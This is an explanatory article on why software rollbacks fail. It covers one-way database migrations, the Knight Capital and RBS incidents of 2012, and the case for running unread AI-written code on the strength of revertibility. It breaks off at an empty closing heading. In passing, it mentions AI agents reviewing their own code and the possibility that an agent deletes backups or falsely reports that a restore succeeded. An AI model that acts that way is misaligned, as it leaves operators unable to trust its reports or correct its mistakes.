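# When rollback fails: one-way migrations, corrupted state and stranded commitments

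## What a rollback restores and what it leaves behind

A software rollback replaces the running version of a system with an earlier one to undo a change. Operators try it first when a release goes wrong, because the earlier version worked before the release and they can restore it without first finding the fault. This often stops the problem within minutes. But the new version may have changed data, devices or obligations that the old version does not control, so the restored code may no longer suit its environment. For instance, when the trading firm Knight Capital removed new code from its servers during an incident in August 2012, it made the fault worse.

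### Terms

Engineers keep a program's text in version control, a tool that records every change and can reproduce the text exactly as it stood at any earlier point. Each such fixed state is a version, and deployment installs a version on the machines that serve users. On a single device, the new version simply replaces the old one. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains that operators of a large service replace the software on a few machines at a time so that the others can keep working. Old and new versions therefore run side by side for a while and read each other's data.

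State is everything a system stores that outlives the running program, such as customer records, settings, queues of waiting jobs and counters. Most of it sits in databases. A database's schema defines its tables, their columns, the type of value each column accepts, and rules such as "every order must have a customer". A migration is a scripted change to a schema or to stored data, such as splitting a column of full names into first names and surnames. Many releases come with a migration, which runs once, around the time of the deployment.

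A backup is a copy of stored data from a particular moment. Some databases also offer snapshots, which are faster. The database marks a moment and then tracks every page of data that changes, so going back means restoring only those pages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of a system's state that an operator or a program can return to later.

Database engineers also use "rollback" in a narrower sense, to mean cancelling a transaction, and some of the confidence people place in rollback may come from there. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. Until the program commits the group, the database can cancel all of it. Redgate, a maker of database tools, recommends running migrations inside a transaction where the database allows it, so that a migration that fails halfway leaves the old structure and all the data intact. After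 the commit, the database can no longer cancel the changes, so the choices are to run a script that reverses them or to restore a backup. Redgate regards restoring a backup as a last resort on a live system.

Instead of rolling back, a team can roll forward, which means repairing a bad change by releasing another. (AWS uses "roll-forward" more loosely, for any upgrade.) In its guidance for Azure customers, Microsoft treats an emergency fix as the practical choice when the repair is small. It also cautions that the "last known good" state, which teams aim to restore in a rollback, is not necessarily the previous version of the application.

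### Code, data and the outside world

For the purposes of a rollback, a running system has three parts: the code (c), the stored data (d) and the outside world (w). The outside world is whatever the system affects but its operators cannot rewrite, such as customers' inboxes, other companies' computers and parcels already out for delivery.

A release installs new code, and a migration may rewrite some of the existing data at once. The new code keeps writing data, sending messages and taking payments for as long as it runs. By the time anybody notices a fault, the code, the data and the world outside the system have all changed. A plain rollback restores only the old code. It leaves the changed data in place and does not recall the messages or refund the payments.

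Research on fault tolerance has long recognized that a rollback cannot undo a system's effects on the outside world. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues define the outside world as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the notes it has handed out. Before releasing any output, a system using the protocols in their survey must therefore make sure that, after any later failure, it could recover the state from which it sent that output.

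The combination (c, d′, w′) may never have existed before. Until the release, c had only run on data that it or its predecessors wrote, but after the rollback it runs on data from its successor. In a passage that Willison (2022) quotes from their paper, the engineers of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, write that the state after a rollback can differ from the state before the release, and that teams often forget to test for this. Before every deployment, the DynamoDB engineers upgrade the software, deliberately roll it back and test the result.

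According to AWS, such a test has to check that each version can read what the other wrote. Its example is a release that starts compressing data before saving it. Once the new version has saved one compressed record, the old version can no longer read everything in the store, because it has no decompression step.

An essay called *You can't have a rollback button* shows the problem in a few lines of Python. Version one fetches a value from a cache (a fast temporary store in front of the database) and turns it into a whole number. Version two, the bad release, writes the letter x into the cache where a 1 belongs, and crashes. Restoring version one leads to the same error, because the x is still in the cache. The fix is a third version, which catches the error and gets the right value from the database. The essay concludes that web applications have no versions, only a current state, and that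 repair has to go forwards. This is too strong as a rule for every release, since one that changes the colour of a menu leaves d and w much as any other hour of trading would. But the essay is right that a rollback button restores the code and not the data the code has written.

### An hour of wrong prices

Suppose an online shop sells kettles at £40. At ten o'clock it releases a new pricing routine with a misplaced decimal point, and the kettles go on sale at £4. By eleven, 300 customers have ordered 500 kettles, and another 40 have bought other goods at the right prices. The engineers notice the odd sales figures and restore the old version, and the next visitor sees a kettle at £40.

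The code is now exactly what it was at half past nine, but the database still holds 300 orders at the wrong price. The stock table shows 100 kettles, down from 600 at ten. The shop has taken £2,000 for goods worth £20,000, and customers have received 300 confirmation e-mails. The old version works correctly, so it treats the 300 orders like any others and passes them to the warehouse. In the cache demonstration the restored program crashed, which gets people's attention, but here every monitoring screen is green.

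Restoring last night's backup, or a snapshot taken at five to ten, brings back the old stock count but also deletes the 40 good orders. Redgate's *Rollback and Recovery Troubleshooting; Challenges and Strategies* explains in its discussion of snapshots that once valid transactions have come in, an operator cannot undo only the bad changes. The system is then at (c, d, w′), and 300 people hold confirmations of orders that the shop has no record of.

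Elnozahy and colleagues define a consistent state as one in which, if the receiver's records show that a message arrived, the sender's records show that it was sent. Recovery only has to produce a state that could have occurred in a correct run without failures, even if it never did. They wrote this about processes inside a system, but the message test extends easily to a customer's inbox. The plain rollback passes because the orders and e-mails agree, even though both are wrong. Restoring the backup looks more thorough but fails the test, because the customer has e-mails that the restored records don't show as sent.

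The shop therefore has to correct the data and deal with the effects outside the system directly. A script can find every kettle sold at £4 between ten and eleven, but the managers, and perhaps a lawyer, have to decide whether to honour those orders. If they cancel, they refund the money and send a second e-mail, though customers will still have received the first. An action that makes good an earlier one without erasing it is called a compensation. Until the shop delivers or compensates, the 300 orders are stranded commitments, which are obligations that the new version created and that remain after the old version is back. Once the vans leave at noon, the shop has passed a point of no return, after which it cannot restore the earlier situation without more expense or effort than it would accept.

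### The case for running code that nobody has read

AI systems produce code faster than people can read it. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, contrasts a developer who once wrote 200 lines in a day, and understood the decisions in them, with one who now generates 5,000 in an hour. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Its commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the bottleneck finding, but less easily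 explains the gap in understanding.

One response is to rely on rollback instead of understanding the code beforehand. Cline, a coding agent (an AI system that writes code and can run commands), saves a snapshot of the project's files after every step. Its documentation says that users therefore need not review each change carefully before they approve it. They can let the agent move fast and roll back if something breaks: "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* recommends a similar feature for taking on more ambitious tasks, "knowing you can always return to a prior code state". That feature restores code, but the same announcement says it does not cover the effects of commands that the agent runs in the terminal.

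Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, extends the argument from the developer's own machine to live services. At Rootly, which sells incident-management software, AI is the main author of over 80% of proposed code changes. One agent flipped the wrong feature flag in the wrong system while moving the company's flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on and off, from one provider to another. A feature stayed broken for hours in staging, the rehearsal copy of the service. The code was correct and the tests passed, so Rousseau thinks no reviewer would have caught the error. Rousseau would therefore have engineers work on detecting faults quickly after release and on automatic rollback, but adds, "I won't claim it works yet."

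A similar argument relies on rolling forward. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that grew from three engineers to seven and whose coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines of code in five months. People could review the roughly 1,500 changes but did not have to, because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, and Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes.

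Other engineers who have stopped reading every line of code still want some safeguard in its place. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* accepts that safety must move out of the code and into staged releases, monitoring and rollback, but raises the concern that users will suffer for the speed. charity.wtf's *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026) welcomes code that can be thrown away and regenerated, but places lasting value in stored data and users' experience. In the terms used above, c has become easy to replace, but d and w have not.

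Some survey evidence suggests that the ability to undo helps. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google, found that AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in team performance where people often used the undo features of version control, which DORA calls a "psychological safety net". But frequent undoing did not directly reduce the instability of software delivery, which was higher where people used more AI. DORA also tested whether fast AI-assisted fixes reduce the harm from instability and found no evidence that they do. These findings are correlations between people's own reports, and the measure of undoing concerns reverted code, so they tell us little about whether data was restored or customers returned.

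The argument itself is a comparison of costs, and it is easier to examine when written out. Suppose that reading a change costs k and lowers the chance of a bad release from p to q. A bad release costs h for each of the t hours before the revert, in losses that simply stop (visitors who give up on a broken page, say), plus r for the labour of reverting, plus s for everything the revert leaves behind. Skipping the reading pays when

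(p − q) × (ht + r + s) < k.

If reading costs £200 and lowers the risk by five percentage points, skipping it pays as long as a bad release costs less than £4,000. With good monitoring t is short, and with good tools r is tiny, so the cost of a bad release depends almost entirely on s, which the slogan about nearly free mistakes leaves out. If the shop honours its orders, s is £18,000. The “risk” p is not fixed either. *You can't have a rollback button* warns that developers who wrongly believe they can reverse their mistakes quickly will take more foolish risks.

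The argument being tested is that nobody needs to understand AI-written code before using it, because its operators can revert it. This argument depends on seven premises. A general permission to run unread code requires all of them, though a given revert may require only two or three.

1. The old version, put back, behaves as it did before. The shop's old routine charges £40 again, and the settings and neighbouring programs it relies on still work with it.
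2. The old version fits the present structure of the database. If the kettle release had also renamed the price column, the old code would be asking for a column that no longer exists.
3. The data are sound, or somebody notices the fault while a sound copy still exists. A kettle at £4 shows up within the hour. A rounding error of a penny could outlast every backup the shop keeps.
4. The operators can reach the machine, and the machine accepts the old version. This is a small matter for a server in the shop's own rack and a larger one for a device in a customer's house.
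5. Somebody can withdraw the outside effects or make them good, as the shop does with a refund.
6. The means of undoing are beyond the reach of whatever needs undoing, and reports about them are true. The faulty program, or the agent running it, cannot delete the backups, and when a log or an agent reports that a restore succeeded, it did.
7. The operators can still separate the change from later work. If colleagues spend the following month building a loyalty scheme on top of the new pricing routine, they can no longer take out the routine and leave the scheme standing.

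## Putting old code back into changed surroundings: Knight Capital and RBS, 2012

The first of the seven premises is that the old version, once restored, behaves as it did before. This can fail even when the code is identical, because a program's behaviour also depends on its inputs, and a release often changes those. In the summer of 2012, two large financial firms restored old software during incidents about six weeks apart, and both made their problems worse.

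### A flag with two meanings

Knight Capital, of Jersey City, handled share orders for other brokers and traded for itself, which together made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

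Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. Other parts of Knight's platform passed it "parent" orders, for instance to buy 1,000 shares. For each parent order, SMARS sent one or more "child" orders to outside trading venues, depending on what was on offer there.

SMARS contained an old feature called Power Peg. While Power Peg worked on a parent order, a counter added up the shares traded, and the feature stopped when the total reached the size of the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 its programmers wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. The move disabled Power Peg's stop, so the feature would keep trading after it had filled an order. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, but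 the defect did no harm for seven years because no order activated the feature.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a pilot scheme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. Orders for the scheme would activate this code through a flag, a yes-or-no field attached to each order. Knight reused an old flag, for which "yes" had once activated Power Peg. It intended to delete Power Peg in the same release, so that "yes" would activate only the new code. This plan was sound as long as every server received the release and kept it.

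From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. Installing in stages normally lets operators catch a fault while it is small, but they could learn very little from these stages because the exchange's scheme had not started and presumably no live order yet carried the flag.

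### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 on the first morning of the scheme, orders meant for trading before the official opening reached SMARS. An internal Knight system began sending e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the feature that would go wrong when the market opened at 9:30, and by then a group of Knight staff had received 97 of these e-mails. The SEC accepts that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff did not generally read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem, before or after the opening.

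At 9:30 the seven servers with the new code handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's platform recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to SMARS. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop SMARS. Several kinds of trade ended up in that account, so staff could not quickly work out the source of the position.

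Knight's technology team searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, the standard response to a suspected bad release. This made things worse, because more incoming orders then activated the Power Peg code on those servers too.

Two things determined what a SMARS server did with an order: the code on the server and the flag on the order.

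| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Ordinary routing | Power Peg, with no working stop |
| New code | Ordinary routing | Retail Liquidity Program, handled correctly |

Until late July, all eight servers ran the old code and no orders carried the flag, a safe combination shown in the top left of the table. The release was supposed to move every server to the new code, in the bottom row, before flagged orders began to arrive. When the engineers removed the new code from seven servers, they returned those servers to the top row. They did nothing about the incoming orders, which still carried the flag with its new meaning, so the seven servers landed in the top right. Knight had not used that combination since 2003, and had never used it with the counter in its new place.

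Any reused flag carries this risk. A flag holds only a yes or a no, and the program that reads it determines what that means. While old and new versions run side by side, or while operators might still return to the old one, the same "yes" has two meanings. A team can safely reuse a retired flag only once no version that reads it the old way can still run. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it and treated the orders as ordinary ones. Some customer orders would then have missed the new scheme, which is a much smaller problem.

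The incident began before the rollback, with an incomplete installation that exposed a feature Knight had broken in 2005. The SEC (2013) named those two errors as the critical missteps when it announced the settlement. Its order does not give the time at which Knight removed the new code, or estimate how much of the loss followed from the removal. If SMARS spread its orders evenly across the servers, the removal could have raised the share of flagged orders reaching Power Peg from one in eight to all of them, but the SEC gives no such breakdown. It is also unclear how many customer orders reached Power Peg because of the removal. The SEC describes the 212 orders that Power Peg processed as having arrived before the market opened, yet it also finds that the removal caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate the feature. It would therefore go too far to blame the rollback for the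 whole loss. The rollback matters here because the old version, though put back correctly on seven servers, did something that it had not done there the week before.

### Which trades the exchange cancelled

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million per order. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which means it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them to settle.

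Knight could not trade its way back to where it started because its own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that the firm's buying drove up the prices of many shares, which it then had to sell for less.

Knight would have avoided most of the loss if the exchange had cancelled the trades. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, among them Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood and Quicksilver Resources, The Trade reported. Its test was a price at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick. Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so that it would not have to buy back so many of the mistaken trades,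 but the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, complained on television that "by any definition this was an error," the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported.

Knight had no say in whether its trades could be undone. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, defended the existing rules in a statement summarised by the law firm CMS (2012), arguing that clear rules about which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty. Her argument has some merit, since the people on the other side of Knight's trades had bought and sold at prices they believed were real, and many had presumably traded again since. But exchanges have not always been so strict. The brokers at Themis Trading later contrasted Knight's treatment with that of Goldman Sachs, which got a bailout for its errant options orders, and suspected that the exchanges' commercial interests might explain the difference.

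Knight therefore had to sell the shares at whatever price it could get. According to Reuters' *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, it cut its total position from about $7 billion at one point to about $4.6 billion by the end of the day. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated, at a discount according to Infowarrior's *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, a mailing-list copy of a New York Times story. On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had removed the software from its systems and sold the entire position, at a loss of about $440 million. The loss in Knight Capital Group's third-quarter results was $461.1 million, including later costs related to the incident.

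The firm did not survive for long on its own. Goff (2012), in *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*, compares the loss with the $365 million in cash Knight held at the end of June. Its shares fell 75% in two days, and some of its largest customers sent their orders elsewhere. On 6 August a group that included the trading firm Getco and the broker TD Ameritrade put in $400 million in return for the right to about 267 million new shares at roughly $1.50 each. Getco agreed in December to buy the whole firm for $3.75 a share, according to Associated Press' *Getco buying Knight Capital in cash and stock deal* (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013) reports that the merger closed on 1 July 2013 and Joyce resigned two days later. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty that October.

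### What would have stopped the orders

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders, whatever code was on the servers. It would also have interrupted legitimate business, because the router accounted for 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, and left Knight holding whatever it had already bought. But Popper estimated that leaving it connected was costing Knight about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself malfunctioned, and criticised it for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router could also have stopped automatically, long before the position reached billions of dollars, if Knight had compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it or tied the $2 million limit to a cut-off.

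Knight could also have cleared the flag at its source. If the programs that passed orders to SMARS had stopped setting it, new orders would have moved to the left-hand column of the table, where both versions were harmless. Somebody would still have had to stop Power Peg on the orders it was already working through. Knight rolled back only the receiver, SMARS. When a release changes both a sender and a receiver, the rollback needs to cover both, and the sender needs to stop using the new meaning before the receiver goes back to the old code.

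Knight could also have rolled forward by copying the new code to the eighth server, or switched that server off. Both repairs were small, but they required knowing that one server differed from the rest, and the engineers evidently did not know this during the incident. Comparing the installed files would have revealed the difference, and the 97 e-mails were a strong hint about what to look for. The SEC thinks a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

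Knight could also have made the old version safe to return to by deleting Power Peg in a separate release, checking that it was gone from all eight servers, and reusing the flag only in a later release. Rolling back the later release would then have left no Power Peg code on the servers for a flagged order to activate. This would have required one extra release and more time.

Disconnection is the only one of these remedies that needs no diagnosis. Rolling back safely at Knight required knowing what the old code would do with a flagged order, even though a rollback appears to need no diagnosis either. The new code was correct, but nobody at Knight understood the firm's old code well enough, and it had been unused since 2003. This is awkward for the argument for running unread code, because a careful reader of the release had a fair chance of noticing that it reused the flag of a feature it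 was meant to delete, and of asking what would happen on a server that still had the feature.

### The upgrade that RBS backed out

The Royal Bank of Scotland group, which included NatWest and Ulster Bank, had run into a different problem that June. The *Final Notice* (2014) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators, describes what happened.

Banks generally update their accounts in the evening. A program called a batch scheduler queues the jobs and makes sure they run in the right order. These jobs cover withdrawals and deposits, payrolls, payments between banks and changes of address. The day's batch is complete when all the balances are final. NatWest and Ulster Bank shared a scheduler. RBS had a separate one, but some of its updates depended on information from the other two banks.

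On Sunday 17 June 2012 the group's technology staff upgraded the shared scheduler from Version 1, which they could no longer support properly, to Version 2A, a patched form of Version 2. During the first full run, on Monday evening, the mainframe used more of its capacity than normal and slowed down, and several batches failed. Internal specialists re-ran the failed batches by entering commands by hand, so the complete batch still ran that night.

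On Tuesday the staff "backed out" the upgrade, the banks' term for a rollback. Version 1 had been in service until that weekend, so its behaviour must have seemed predictable. But once it was back, a significant number of jobs failed to appear in the queues, and unprocessed work began to build up. The staff did not know that Version 2A was incompatible with Version 1. The FCA attributes the incompatibility to the patch, but does not describe how the patch made jobs disappear.

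Before the upgrade, the staff had successfully tested a rollback from Version 2 to Version 1, but they had not tested one from Version 2A, the version they installed. The FCA found a second error in the tests, whose queues did not contain a realistic volume and mix of jobs. Even a test from Version 2A might therefore have passed, if the fault appeared only under the load of an ordinary working day.

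Technical staff then reloaded the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had largely finished Tuesday's batch for NatWest but not the one for Ulster Bank. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and the next day's batch started before the current one had ended. Files and queued jobs from several days were now in the system together and interfered with each other. The order of jobs matters because if a scheduler processes Wednesday's rent payment before Tuesday's salary, for instance, the customer may appear to be overdrawn. By this stage, reinstalling Version 2A would not by itself have sorted the mixed-up jobs into their proper days.

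Staff had stabilised processing at RBS and NatWest by 25 June, and then concentrated on Ulster Bank. Its scheduler was not fully working again until 10 July, three weeks after the rollback. The group's system for international trade documents took until 18 July to recover.

The incident affected at least 6.5 million customers in the United Kingdom, about a tenth of the population. Cash machines mostly stayed on but displayed out-of-date balances. Some customers could not withdraw their money, and others were stranded abroad without cash. The banks charged or paid the wrong interest, processed standing orders late and entered some transactions twice. Companies could not pay their staff. People who had no account with the group were also affected, because payments they were counting on did not arrive. The banks let customers spend up to £200 by debit card while the balances were unreliable.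 They later paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms who were not customers. The FCA fined them £42 million, and the PRA (2014), the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, fined them a further £14 million.

The FCA found that the incompatibility, together with the incomplete batches that followed, was the actual cause of what customers went through. The upgrade was already failing before the rollback, and Version 2A might have collapsed later in the week, on a night when the specialists could not keep up. The PRA dates the incident from Monday 18 June, the night of the first troubled run, while the FCA dates it from Tuesday, when staff backed the upgrade out. Monday's run did complete, however, and the weeks of disordered accounts came after the rollback.

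The group was spending over £1 billion a year on maintaining its technology, so a lack of money does not explain the failure. The FCA also judged that staff responded satisfactorily once the trouble had started. There had been an early warning in 2010, when the group's internal auditors examined the procedures for backing out changes to the same scheduler software. They could not test the controls fully because staff had kept too little documentation of the steps they took in earlier back-outs and changes. The auditors did not think this serious enough to mention in their final report.

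### What a rollback test has to reproduce

At Knight, the old version ran as written, but on orders whose flag had acquired a new meaning. At RBS, the old version would very likely have kept working if the bank had never upgraded. It failed after the bank rolled back from Version 2A, something nobody had tried.

A successful rollback test is evidence only about moving from one particular version to another with particular data and inputs, not about the old version in general. Versions 1, 2 and 2A allow three possible steps backwards, and RBS had tested one of them. In general, n versions allow n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 45 for ten versions. Operators don't need to test them all, because in an emergency they usually want to go from the installed version to the one before it. But the test has to start from exactly what they installed, including the last small patch.

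Besides the right pair of versions, a useful rollback test needs the surroundings that the new version will have created. These exist only after the new version has been running or somebody has simulated them. If Knight had rehearsed its rollback in July with a recording of that month's orders, the test would have passed, because none of those orders would have carried the flag. To catch the fault, the engineers would have had to run the old code on August's orders. Similarly, RBS needed to test with queues that Version 2A had filled with a normal day's work.

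The comparison of costs in the first section needs another term to allow for this. It treated the hourly loss as ending with the revert. If instead there is a probability u that the revert fails or makes matters worse, at an extra cost f, then skipping the reading pays when

(p − q) × (ht + r + s + uf) < k.

The first premise amounts to setting u at zero. For RBS, redress and fines alone came to nearly £127 million, although the fines also punished years of weak controls. For an ordinary company, f will be far smaller but can still matter. In the earlier example, skipping the reading was worthwhile only while a bad release cost less than £4,000. If a failed revert costs £100,000, a u of 4% adds an expected £4,000 to each bad release, which reaches that limit before any other harm is counted. We cannot tell from Knight and RBS how large u usually is, because successful rollbacks do not lead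 to enforcement notices. A team can estimate u only by reverting its own releases under realistic conditions and counting the failures.

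## Database changes that have no inverse, and how to stage them

The second premise, that the old version fits the database's current structure, fails when a migration has removed something the old code needs. To run the old code again, operators need a down-migration, a script meant to reverse the migration. Many tools let engineers write one alongside the migration, but for some changes no script can restore what was there.

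### When a down-migration can exist

Treat the migration as a function m, which takes the old contents x of the database and produces the new contents m(x). A down-migration is a function d in the opposite direction. It restores everything if

d(m(x)) = x for every x.

Such a d exists only if m never maps two different contents to the same result. If m(x₁) = m(x₂) for different x₁ and x₂, d receives the same input in both cases and can return only one answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

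This condition covers a database that nobody has touched since the migration. Usually, though, the new code has been running for an hour or a week and has written rows of its own. The contents are then some y, which need not be m(x) for any x at all. The down-migration still has to turn y into something the old code can use. To lose nothing on the way, it also has to satisfy

m(d(y)) = y for every y that the new code can produce,

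so that migrating forwards again would bring back the same contents. This second condition is easy to miss, because a test that migrates a database up and straight down again never meets a new row. In short, the old rows have to return and the new rows have to fit. Teams often migrate so that the database can hold something it could not hold before, and in that case some of the new rows will probably not fit.

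### Four migrations, row by row

Suppose the kettle shop drops the delivery notes column from its orders table. Order 71 said "Leave with Mrs Patel", but the table would look the same after the migration if it had said "Ring twice", so no script can work out from the table which note to restore. DbSchema, which makes a database design tool, tried a similar change on a small demonstration database in *Rolling Back a Database Schema Change*. Before the migration dropped the column of time estimates, 30 of 31 tasks had one, for a total of 252 hours. The reverse script put the column back, but it was empty for all 31 tasks. New orders are easier to handle because the down-migration can give each one a blank note, or a stock phrase if the old code doesn't accept blanks.

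Next, the shop merges its first-name and surname fields. "Anna Maria" with "Lopez" becomes "Anna Maria Lopez", and so does "Anna" with "Maria Lopez". A rollback script that splits the name at the last space will get the second customer wrong. If the old table requires both names, it also can't accept a new customer who signed up as "Sukarno".

Rounding numbers also loses their original values. DbSchema changed a column in a PostgreSQL database from two decimal places to none and back. Estimates of 5.50 and 3.50 hours became 6 and 4, then 6.00 and 4.00, without an error message. Every value from 5.50 to 6.49 becomes 6. The new whole numbers fit the old column, so the old code will run and nothing will look broken.

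The last migration is the reverse case. The shop's orders used to be either "paid" or "shipped", and the shop now also allows "on hold" and "part-refunded". This changes no existing rows, so those rows need no work in a rollback. Then order 72 goes on hold, and the shop restores the old code, which doesn't handle that status. A down-migration that changes "on hold" to "paid" will cause the parcel to be sent, and one that changes it to "shipped" will hide the order from the warehouse. Any script that reduces four statuses to two has to give the same status to some orders that had different ones.

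| Migration | Do the old rows return? | Do the new rows fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the delivery note | No, the column comes back empty | Yes, with an invented note |
| Merge two name fields | No, the split is a guess | Not if a customer has one name |
| Round a number | No | Yes |
| Allow two more statuses | Yes | No |

Loosening a database rule can prevent a rollback by letting in data that the old rule forbids. In DbSchema's demonstration, one migration raised the maximum length of a label from 40 characters to 80 and dropped the rule that labels within a project must be unique. While it was live, the application added a label of 41 characters and a second label called "bug". The reverse script then failed on both rules. DbSchema had to delete the duplicate and shorten the long name before it could restore the old structure.

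### What database theory says about inverses

Researchers have studied this problem for schema mappings, which specify how data under one schema should appear under another. A mapping can permit several results for the same source data, so even defining its inverse took work. *Inverting schema mappings* (2006) requires that a mapping followed by its inverse amount to the identity, much like d(m(x)) = x above.

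*The Inverse*, a set of lecture slides by Pérez (2010), gives a simple test that every invertible mapping must pass: two different source databases must not have the same set of permitted results. Three small mappings fail it. One drops a column, so the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3) both become 1. Another combines two tables into one and loses the record of which table each row came from. The third splits a table of pairs into two separate lists. A shop that sells red kettles and blue toasters then has the same lists as one that sells blue kettles and red toasters, although no value has disappeared. Passing the test guarantees an inverse for an ordinary migration, which has one definite result, but not for a mapping with several permitted results.

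Exact inverses are rare, according to Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2007) in *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings*, so theorists have defined weaker ones. In their survey *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings*, Arenas, Pérez and colleagues (2009) describe the maximum recovery, a reverse mapping that brings back as much sound information as possible. Every mapping in the class most studied for data exchange has one. For a dropped column, it amounts to restoring the rows with an unknown value in that column. The empty column in DbSchema's test was therefore the best result any script could have produced from the data that remained.

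In *Enhanced Inversion of Schema Evolution with Provenance*, Auge (2022) classifies 15 common schema operations and finds that about half have an exact inverse, including renaming a column, adding a column and creating a table. However, an inverse counts as exact if it restores the old data, even if it loses new data. For example, undoing the addition of a column means dropping it, which deletes whatever the new code has stored there.

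Auge also shows that a sequence of operations is only as reversible as its least reversible step. If a migration drops one column and makes nine reversible changes, the whole migration is irreversible, so somebody should check the script for dropped columns even if an AI system wrote it and nobody reads the rest.

Auge's remedy is to save the lost values in a side table. In one example, a migration combines a student's points from two modules into a single figure. If that figure is a total, the side table needs only one of the two original numbers, because subtracting it from the total gives the other. The migration now produces both m(x) and the information m(x) leaves out, so no two different old databases give the same pair. This makes the old rows recoverable, but it doesn't help with a new order that is on hold.

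### Migrations that fail halfway

Undoing a migration that succeeded differs from cleaning up one that failed. Suppose the seventh of a migration's ten statements fails. The new code has not started, and the operators just want the database as it was before the migration.

PostgreSQL can undo most changes to a database's structure, such as creating, altering or dropping a table, if the transaction containing them hasn't been committed. The exceptions are adding or dropping a whole database or a tablespace, which is a storage location. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* attributes this ability to the write-ahead log, where PostgreSQL records each change before making it in the main data files. When DbSchema added a column inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction, the column was gone.

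MySQL generally cannot roll back a schema change. DbSchema opened a transaction, edited the title of one task, added a column and asked for a rollback. Both changes remained, because adding the column had committed the edit as well. According to the MySQL manual, earlier versions kept table descriptions in files and non-transactional tables, so the server had to commit at intermediate points. Since version 8.0, MySQL has kept these descriptions in a transactional store, and a single schema change now either completes or leaves no change. But each schema change still commits any open transaction before it runs, so a migration that fails at its seventh statement leaves the first six in place.

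An ordinary down-migration will not clean up after a migration that stops partway. Redgate's *Rollbacks, Undos and Undonts* explains that an undo script starts from a known version, whereas a half-finished migration leaves the database in an unknown state. A clean-up script therefore has to check whether each change happened before reversing it. Engineers can write this script when they write the migration, while they still remember what each statement does.

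A team cannot delay the commit to test the new code, because altering a table usually takes PostgreSQL's strictest lock, which blocks all other reads and writes on that table until the transaction ends. Rolling back the transaction therefore offers an exact undo only while there are no new rows to lose. PostgreSQL can also run a later reverse script in a transaction. When DbSchema ran its reverse script one statement at a time, the first statement succeeded and the other two failed, leaving a structure that matched neither release. When the script ran inside a transaction, the same failure left the database unchanged.

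### What migration tools promise and refuse

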